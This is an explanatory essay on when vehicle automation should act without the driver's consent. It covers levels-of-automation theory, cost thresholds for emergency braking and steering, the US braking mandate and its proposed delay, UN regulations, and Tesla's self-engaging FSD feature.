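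Urgency best explains why emergency systems act without being asked. UNECE defines a risk of imminent collision as one where braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s, that point comes 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres away, or three seconds before impact. If the car asked for permission and the driver took 1.5 seconds to answer, only 45 metres would remain. Stopping in that distance would require braking at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

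Asking the driver before ACC starts does almost no harm by comparison, because a driver who takes a minute to answer just drives manually for another minute. Asking wouldn't make sense for stability control, because the driver has no pedal for braking a single wheel and so couldn't do the job instead.

There is no time to get the driver's consent during an emergency, but the manufacturer could get it in advance by leaving emergency braking off until the driver turns it on. One reason not to do this is that almost every driver would agree to braking that prevents a crash. Another is that the braking also protects people in front of the car, and a driver can't decline that protection on a pedestrian's behalf.

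### Ten levels of automation

Researchers were studying how much a computer should do without a person's approval long before cars had these systems. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, at first for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table follows a simplified version that *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces. The car examples fit it only approximately.

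| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything | Driving without assistance |
| 2 to 4 | Offers a full set of options, a few of them, or just one | A navigation system that suggests a route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A driver-confirmed lane change |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | A system-initiated lane change with notice |
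| 7 to 9 | Acts, then always informs the person, does so only if asked, or decides whether to | Emergency braking, with a message on the display |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | A system that blocks a lane change and that the driver can't override |

Up to level 5, the computer acts only with the person's approval. From level 6, it can act on its own decision, which conflicts with the principle of "human-centred automation" that a person must keep final authority.

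A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, though. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A collision warning automates the first two stages almost completely but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver, while emergency braking automates all four.

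ACC does too once it is running, so by this measure the two are equally automated. They differ in the earlier decision to let the system take control, which has its own level on the scale. With an ordinary ACC button, that decision is at level 1. If the car offers to start the system and waits for the driver to agree, it is at level 5. If the car starts the system by itself and shows a message, it is at level 7.

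Inagaki calls such a handover a "trading" of control, because responsibility for a function passes from the person to the computer or back. The debate over the ACC button is about whether the driver or the computer should start the trade.

### When a person has no time to decide

The collision avoidance system in airliners stays at level 4. It instructs the pilots to climb, for example, and they have five seconds to begin, but it doesn't fly the aircraft for them. The system sometimes gives unnecessary instructions, and this arrangement lets pilots ignore one they know is wrong. A system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot doesn't respond, takes over and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

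Inagaki describes a crash that a more active system might have prevented. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. It is hard to think of a reason to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so a computer that retracted the brakes would almost certainly have been doing what the pilots wanted.

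An engine failure during take-off is a harder problem. The pilot should abort the take-off if the plane is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing. Pilots may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start braking. The alert may also be false, or pilots may mistake a burst tire for a failed engine.

Inagaki compared the expected losses from leaving the decision to the pilot and from giving it to the computer. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, it depends on the circumstances. He also considered a clearer display that would show "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In experiments he ran with two colleagues, this display helped, but decisions were still less accurate than when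 authority could pass between the person and the computer.

Clearer signals can help a driver keep track of lane centring over several minutes, but this result means that even a perfect message may come too late when the driver has only a second or two to respond.

In a 1993 laboratory study that Inagaki cites, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. Sleepy drivers might likewise be less likely to switch on lane centring when they need help most, which is a real argument for engaging it automatically. But a 1991 study found that people managed one of their tasks more efficiently if they chose for themselves when to automate another. Neither study involved driving or showed that a tired person would supervise automation well once it was on.

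### Warning the driver or acting for them

Inagaki and Sheridan applied this kind of reasoning to cars. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes sharply and the driver behind does nothing. The car's computer checks whether the situation is dangerous, then whether the driver is already braking. If it detects danger and no braking, it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes.

The computer can be wrong about either. Let s be the chance that it recognises a real danger, d the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't responding, and w the chance that the driver reacts properly to a warning. If the computer's two errors are independent, then

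- a warning prevents the crash with probability s × d × w
- automatic braking prevents it with probability s × d.

With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. Since w can't be more than 1, braking can never do worse than warning on this measure. This follows almost directly from assuming that the brakes always work and that braking is enough to avoid the crash. The harder problem is that the computer may detect a danger that isn't there. This is equally likely under both designs, but a false warning annoys the driver, while false braking may cause a car behind to hit them.

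Waiting longer before deciding would give the computer more information and reduce its false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the delay hurts a warning system more than a braking system, because the driver needs time to react to the warning.

In their second case, the driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The computer has to infer the driver's intention, perhaps from repeated glances at the mirror, which is less reliable than checking whether a foot is on the brake. It can then warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel ("soft protection"), or temporarily ignore the driver's steering ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most crashes, but it also blocks safe lane changes when the computer is wrong.

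In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They didn't fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more crashes than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that prevents them from doing what they want. But the computer in these experiments never made a mistake, and drivers might have liked automatic braking much less if it had sometimes stopped the car unnecessarily.

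Their conjecture fits the common emergency systems quite well. Stability control helps the car go where the driver is steering, and a driver who signals before crossing a lane marking normally gets no correction. The conjecture fits automatic engagement less well, because a person who is driving well hasn't failed to do anything.

### How sure the car should be

A car can't be certain that a danger is real, so its designers have to decide how likely a real danger must be before the car acts. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, C the harm of a needless intervention, and L the harm that an intervention prevents if the danger is real.

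If the car intervenes, its expected harm from doing so needlessly is (1 − p) × C. If it holds back, the expected harm from failing to help is p × L. Intervening is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a car meets one real emergency per 100,000 km, and its sensors raise a false alarm every 20,000 km. It will then have five false alarms for every real one, so p, the probability that an alarm is real, is 1/6. Preventing the crash avoids 50 units of harm. Needless emergency braking causes 1 unit on average, because usually no vehicle is following closely enough to hit the car. Needless emergency steering causes 10, because the car may swerve into another lane or off the road.

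| Intervention | C | L | How high p must be | Result when p is 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 1 | 50 | 1/51, or about 2% | Justified |
| Steering | 10 | 50 | 10/60, or 1/6 | Breaks even |

Over 100,000 km, emergency braking and emergency steering each prevent 50 units of harm, but needless braking causes 5 units and needless steering causes 50. This is why carmakers introduced emergency braking long before emergency steering, and why a function such as Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion needs stronger evidence of danger before it acts than one that only brakes.

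Braking passes the test, so an alarm is worth acting on even though five out of six are false. This may be hard to explain to a driver whose car has just stopped because of a shadow.

The calculation assumes that the driver wouldn't have avoided the crash anyway. If drivers would have avoided it in 80% of these emergencies, the intervention prevents only 10 units of harm on average instead of 50. Braking is then justified only if p is above 1/11, which it still is, but steering is justified only if p is above 1/2, and p is well below that.

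Designers can improve the odds by having the car wait to brake until the driver has almost no chance of avoiding the crash. Waiting raises L again and gives the sensors more time to rule out false alarms. However, braking later may reduce the speed of the impact instead of preventing it.

The same formula shows why an emergency is a poor model for switching on ACC. A driver on a quiet motorway is probably not seconds from a crash, so starting lane centring at that moment prevents very little harm. Asking the driver first also takes almost no effort, which makes a needless start hard to excuse. Automatic engagement might still prevent enough crashes over millions of miles to be worthwhile, but the case for it has to rest on crash data like those discussed in the previous section.

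A single formula also doesn't show who is harmed. Braking that would help a pedestrian one day may be needless on another and harm the driver behind. Carmakers may worry more about crashes their system causes than about those it fails to prevent, because they are easier to blame for the first kind. They would then set the threshold higher than the formula does.

### Does emergency braking work?

The evidence for emergency braking is much better than the evidence for partial automation. In a 2017 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with a collision warning alone had 27% fewer rear-end crashes, while those with a warning and automatic braking had about 50% fewer. She found a similar result for the Nissans in her later study.

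We would expect a gap like the one between 27% and 50% if many drivers don't react to a warning in time, but it doesn't measure this directly because the cars and their owners may have differed in other ways. IIHS found that emergency braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but made no clear difference on unlit roads in the dark.

False braking is harder to measure, because drivers don't report most of it and a count of complaints means little without the distance driven. Some of the best-known cases involve trucks. NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Some had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers also told regulators about false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail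 on a bend.

Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* reports that a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made a truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median. Land Line belongs to an association of truck drivers that has opposed the proposed requirement for heavy trucks, so it has a reason to emphasise such cases. But the association is right that an 80,000-pound truck isn't just a large car. Needless braking can do more harm in a truck, so C is higher and the threshold for braking should be higher too. But failing to brake can also do more harm in a truck, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

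Software can cause the same trouble in cars. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update for drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. These drivers had chosen to test that software but hadn't asked for changes to their emergency brakes.

### The American rule

Most new cars in the United States already have emergency braking, but there is not yet a binding standard for how well it must work. Congress ordered one in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the main requirements for cars and light trucks:

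- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph.
- It must apply the brakes automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.
- It must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight.

NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The standard also forbids any way of switching emergency braking off, with narrow exceptions for law enforcement, according to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. American drivers would then be unable to stop the system from acting, either in advance or during an emergency. This is defensible if false braking is rare, but if it is common, a driver whose car keeps braking for a guardrail can only have it repaired.

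NHTSA therefore has to control false alarms too. Jacob notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the standard tests for them by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The car must not brake hard in either test. Two tests can't represent every shadow and guardrail, but without them a manufacturer could meet the standard by making the automatic braking far too sensitive.

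Carmakers objected soon after NHTSA issued the standard. In November 2024 the agency made small changes but kept the main requirements. The head of the carmakers' trade group called this "a disastrous decision". In January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the requirements.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years after the current deadline. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add procedures to check that cars detect faults in the system. Despite that headline, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts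 the proposal.

NHTSA's reason is that its preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Speed is a problem because a faster car has to start braking earlier. At 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, so it can start braking as late as 0.8 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. From 62 mph it needs 55 metres and has to start two seconds before. The faster car must therefore brake when the obstacle is six times as far away and its sensors provide less information. Waiting for information as reliable as the slower car has would leave it too little distance to stop.

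Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group's complaint that the same government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The complaint is partly justified, but a few carefully maintained robotaxis with expensive sensors don't show that every cheap car can meet the standard by 2029.

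NHTSA forecasts that a two-year delay could eventually lead to around 700 more deaths. But the forecast depends on manufacturers being able to meet the standard, and the agency now doubts that they all can in time. It also fears that it would have to keep some cars off the market. A phased deadline might be a better compromise, with the low-speed requirements taking effect in 2029 and the hardest tests later.

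### When the driver doesn't respond

UN Regulation 79 also allows a "Risk Mitigation Function", which steers the car for a limited time to bring it to a safe stop when the driver has stopped responding, perhaps because they have fainted. The function doesn't have to be part of a Level 2 system, and UNECE applies Regulation 171 to it only if the manufacturer declares that it is. Regulation 171 also requires Level 2 systems to stop the car when the driver ignores all the system's warnings.

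Such a stop takes 14 seconds and 193 metres from 100 km/h if the car brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², so it isn't momentary. The function may control both steering and speed throughout, which looks much more like partial automation than brief emergency braking. SAE International describes a similar stop for a Level 3 car whose user ignores a request to take over, and it leaves that stop outside its levels too.

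Unlike emergency braking, a system that acts when the driver seems unconscious usually has time to warn the driver and wait for a response. A lack of response is useful evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera is right only one time in ten when it first suspects a driver is unconscious, and that 99% of alert drivers respond to the warnings while unconscious ones never do. Out of 1,000 suspected cases, 100 unconscious drivers and 9 alert ones will not respond, so the chance that an unresponsive driver is unconscious is 100/109, or about 92%.

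Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so the car needs the extra certainty that unanswered warnings provide. If a needless stop does 10 units of harm and a necessary one prevents 50, the car should stop only when the probability that a stop is necessary is above 1/6. When the camera first detects a possible problem, that probability is only 1/10, but after the driver fails to answer the warnings it is high enough that the car should stop.

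Because nobody is left to supervise the car, the function stops it instead of driving on to the destination. Even stopping in a live lane may be safer than driving several more miles unsupervised, although a car that can reach the hard shoulder should stop there.

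## Tesla's driver assistance that switches itself on

On 4 September 2026, Tesla's AI team announced that FSD (Supervised) could now start by itself while a person was driving manually. The function, called Automatic Collision Evasion, came with version 14.3.9. Unlike emergency braking, it starts a complete Level 2 system, which can keep driving after the danger has passed.

*Tesla's latest software update is a biggie* (eastexsteve, 2026), a forum post, reproduces Tesla's release notes, which list two scenarios in which driver assistance switches itself on. In the first, a frontal collision is imminent and braking alone may not avoid it. In the second, the car detects that the driver isn't paying enough attention, for example because they are reaching towards the back seat, or that they may have disengaged FSD by accident. Tesla groups inattention with accidental disengagement, but the case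 for switching the system on is much stronger after an accidental disengagement, because the driver had already chosen to use it.

### When it starts and how to stop it

Tesla refers owners to the manual for details, so the limits below come from news reports, including *Tesla'nın Yeni Özelliği* and Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek*.

| | Imminent frontal collision | Inattention or accidental disengagement |
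|---|---|---|
| Speed | Below 85 mph | 22.5 to 85 mph |
| Roads | Controlled-access highways | Any type |
| Other conditions | Working steering, no slippery surface, no pedestrians or cyclists detected | None reported |

The reports disagree about which roads evasive steering works on. Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* describes them as divided highways, which is a looser limit because a divided highway can have junctions, as the one in the Williston crash did.

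According to Teslarati (2026), the function works only on Hardware 4 cars whose owners have bought or subscribed to FSD, and only if FSD and automatic emergency braking are both enabled. Once it starts, the pedals no longer work as drivers expect. The next table compares the function with emergency braking as Tesla's Model S manual describes it in *Collision Avoidance Assist*.

| What the driver does | During emergency braking | During Automatic Collision Evasion |
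|---|---|---|
| Presses the accelerator | A hard press stops the automatic braking | Nothing happens |
| Presses the brake | Pressing and releasing it stops the automatic braking | A light press slows the car but doesn't cancel the manoeuvre |
| Turns the wheel | A sharp turn stops the automatic braking | Firm steering gives the driver control |

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* explains that pressing the brake turns FSD off when the driver has switched it on. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that Tesla changed this for emergencies so that a panicking driver doesn't cancel the manoeuvre by mistake. That is sensible, but it removes the way of taking back control that drivers know best. It is unclear whether hard braking would cancel the manoeuvre. Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) reports that only steering does, while Teslarati mentions only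 light braking.

When Tesla announced the function, it did not say whether owners could turn it off, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. They can presumably do so by disabling either FSD or emergency braking, because the function needs both. Losing emergency braking to avoid emergency steering would not be worthwhile, and the braking comes back on at the next start anyway. Disabling FSD in the settings would make more sense for someone who wants to drive manually, although they would have to enable it again before using it.

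Tesla wrote in the release notes that FSD will "then continue driving" after the danger has passed. This is consistent with Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), which describes a car that drives on after the manoeuvre and then chimes to ask the driver to take over. Tesla doesn't appear to have explained how long FSD waits for the driver to respond, or what it does if the driver doesn't. That matters most when FSD has started because the driver wasn't paying attention.

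### Steering around a hazard

Steering can prevent some crashes that braking can't, especially at high speed. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, but the distance it needs to swerve grows only in proportion to speed.

A car whose tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² needs about 1.4 seconds, at any forward speed, to move the 2.5 metres sideways that would clear a stationary vehicle. It accelerates sideways for the first half of the swerve and decelerates sideways for the second, which takes 2 × √(2.5/5) seconds in total.

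| Speed | Distance needed to stop at 7 m/s² | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 16 metres | 21 metres |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 64 metres | 42 metres |
| 38 m/s (85 mph) | 103 metres | 54 metres |

At 34 mph, braking is a better option than steering around an obstacle. At 67 mph, a car between 64 and 42 metres from the obstacle is too close to stop but can still steer around it. The car covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds, which is too little time to ask the driver for permission. Emergency braking acts without being asked for the same reason.

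A driver is also likely to notice that the car has just swerved. It is less clear whether the car can assess the conditions. It has to establish that the surface isn't slippery, that the next lane is free, and that nobody is standing on the hard shoulder. A pedestrian may be there even if the car hasn't detected one, especially if glare or fog has impaired its cameras.

Electrek mainly objects that a false alarm is much more dangerous when the car steers than when it brakes, which is also why steering has to meet a higher threshold. Electrek says it has documented version 14 swerving towards a ditch for no reason. Teslarati, which is much more favourable to the function, notes that Tesla hasn't published how often it expects the system to intervene or how it will handle false alarms. Without this information, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the function prevents more crashes than it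 causes.

Tesla's history of braking for no reason, which critics also cite, is weaker evidence than it was. In July 2026, NHTSA closed its 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that complaints had fallen to a handful, and attributes the drop to software fixes and Tesla's move to cameras alone. Tesla has apparently reduced one kind of false alarm, though that is little evidence about needless steering.

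MotorBox's *Tesla Automatic Collision Evasion, quando l'auto sterza da sola* (2026) raises the question of who would be responsible if the car swerved into a lane just as another vehicle or a motorcycle arrived. Tesla's general position is that drivers are responsible for the speed and control of the car at all times, whether or not FSD is enabled. That is reasonable if the function merely fails to prevent a crash that the driver was about to have, but not if the car causes one by swerving for no reason, since a surprised driver has almost no time to stop a swerve that lasts 1.4 seconds.

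### Starting because the driver isn't watching

For a few seconds, FSD without a supervisor is almost certainly better than nobody steering at all. Tesla can use this to justify starting FSD because the driver isn't watching the road, even though that seems strange for a system that needs a driver who is. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s reaches towards the back seat and leaves the car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane. The car drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and, with 0.85 metres to spare, reaches the lane marking after 1.6 seconds.

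This is a good argument for starting FSD, but it doesn't justify leaving it on once the driver looks up. The extra benefit also depends on what the car's other systems would miss. Lane-departure correction might have steered the drifting car back, and emergency braking might have stopped it from hitting a vehicle ahead. FSD can also follow a bend or stop for a red light, but the other systems would have prevented some of the same crashes.

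The cabin camera system can also misclassify the driver's movements. A careful look over the shoulder before joining a motorway might resemble a reach towards the back seat. If FSD started at that moment and the accelerator stopped working, the driver could not speed up to join the traffic. Tesla may have designed the software to tell the two movements apart, but it has not published an error rate for this either.

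The argument that drivers need to know who is driving is strongest when FSD starts without a command and the driver is looking away as the display changes. When the chime signals that the car is handing back control, the driver may not know that the car had taken it. They might also resume steering gently, as they normally would, and find that the wheel resists.

FSD can start for an inattentive driver on any type of road, including roads where the driver had good reasons to leave it off. They may have seen roadworks ahead, or remember that FSD handled the next junction badly last week. The car can't easily distinguish a driver who forgot to switch FSD on from one who decided against it. NHTSA is separately investigating 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations involving FSD, so a driver's reluctance to use it may be reasonable.

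Tesla partly addresses consent by having owners enable FSD on the touchscreen and read through the user agreements before they can use it. They have therefore agreed to supervise it in general, even if they didn't ask for it on this trip. But a relative who borrows the car hasn't agreed to anything, and the camera may well catch that person reaching for a bag.

This makes it easier to defend limiting the function to FSD customers. Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla cria sistema que evita acidentes sozinho*, criticises Tesla for requiring a $99-a-month subscription, which leaves out about 85% of owners. The criticism is fair for steering around a crash, because the people in the other vehicle need protection whether or not the Tesla's owner subscribes. But extending the inattention trigger to every owner would mean starting FSD for people who have never agreed to use it.

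A car could respond to inattention in a more limited way, by warning the driver, staying in its lane while they look away, and returning the steering as soon as they are watching the road and holding the wheel firmly. If the driver never responded, the car would come to a safe stop, as UN Regulation 79 allows. Tesla may do something close to this in practice, but the phrase "continue driving" suggests a broader aim.

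### Restoring FSD after an accident with the controls

The case for automatic engagement is strongest when the driver has already turned FSD on and then switched it off by mistake. NHTSA's closing analysis of Autopilot included 111 crashes that occurred after drivers had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. Teslarati describes how a small steering nudge can switch FSD off at the worst moment. Electrek, in a critical article, accepts this use of the function: "If I've accidentally disengaged FSD, sure, catch me."

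Restarting FSD here can prevent a mode error. A driver who has bumped the wheel without noticing still believes that the car is steering, and the restart makes that belief true again. The driver has also already judged the road suitable and agreed to supervise, perhaps only a minute earlier.

Accidental disengagements are hard to recognise. If FSD hasn't detected a cyclist and the driver pulls the wheel to move over, the software could treat this as an accidental disengagement, restart and steer the car back towards the cyclist. The driver can stop it by steering firmly, but has little time to find out that a gentle correction won't work. Checking whether the driver keeps steering would help the software tell the difference, since someone who has taken over deliberately normally will.

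One of the first owner videos appears to show FSD restarting this way. On 28 September, a Tesla owner called Spencer posted that FSD had re-engaged itself just as he was about to hit a kerb, and that the function had "worked flawlessly". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, shared the video and called the function "a guardian angel". The video is a plausible example of what Tesla is trying to do, but a satisfied owner chose to post it, and one clip can't show how often the function helps or whether Spencer would have corrected the steering himself.

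Tesla doesn't seem to have released any results for the function, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have opened an investigation into it. Version 14.3.9 reached drivers in stages during September, so the lack of reported crashes is only weak evidence that the function is safe.

### Would Regulation 171 allow it?

Tesla has released Automatic Collision Evasion only in North America, where Regulation 171 doesn't apply. But it wants to sell FSD across Europe. By October 2026, eight EU countries had approved FSD, but a vote on EU-wide approval had been delayed until December at the earliest, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026).

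The regulation allows a system to go from off to on only after a deliberate action by the driver. Starting FSD for an inattentive person who has been driving manually would break this rule. Reaching into the back seat is deliberate, but it isn't a request for the car to steer, and neither is a setting that the driver enabled months ago.

What happens after an accidental disengagement depends on what the driver did. If a tug on the wheel only overrode the system, the steering may resume by itself, but if the driver braked or switched the system off, the driver has to act again before it resumes. A manufacturer could therefore avoid many accidental disengagements within the rules by treating a light tug as an override rather than a command to switch off.

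The regulation covers sustained assistance, so steering around an obstacle falls mostly outside it. Regulation 79 has separate provisions for emergency steering. But if FSD kept driving for several minutes after the swerve, it would be a Level 2 system that nobody had switched on. Tesla could avoid this by handing control back once the car was stable in a lane, though it would have to make sure the startled driver was ready to take over.

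The muted accelerator would be another obstacle, because under Regulation 171 a driver who accelerates harder than the system takes over the speed. That makes sense in ordinary driving, but during a swerve a panicked press on the accelerator could cause the crash the swerve is meant to avoid. Muting the accelerator is defensible for a second or two of emergency steering, but much less so if it continues while FSD drives on afterwards.

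### Inviting a drowsy driver to switch it on

A car that detects a tired driver can also suggest FSD and let the driver decide. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic US representative from Illinois, has said that such a message in Tesla's cars could encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on.

In September 2026, he wrote to Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, about the misuse of Autopilot and FSD. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. According to *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, he asked whether NHTSA knew about such videos and whether it had assessed Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or when drivers wear sunglasses or a hat to defeat it.

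Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter. The company says both Autopilot and FSD require a "fully attentive" driver with their hands on the wheel.

The videos can't show how often drivers fall asleep, and some people may have been pretending. But if even a few are genuine, Tesla's monitoring doesn't reliably keep drivers awake or stop the car when they fall asleep. That is a problem when a message offers FSD to drowsy drivers, because they most need the monitoring to work.

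The message still has some merit. A tired person who is determined to drive home may be safer if the car keeps itself in its lane, and Tesla's cabin cameras detected fewer signs of fatigue in drivers using FSD than in those driving manually. The driver also has to agree, so they know that FSD is on and can refuse if the road is unsuitable.

However, a drowsy driver is poorly equipped to make that judgement and even less able to supervise FSD for the next hour. Suggesting the system may also persuade them that they are fit to continue, when they should stop and rest. A better message would tell the driver to take a break, offer directions to the nearest safe place to stop, and suggest FSD only for getting there.
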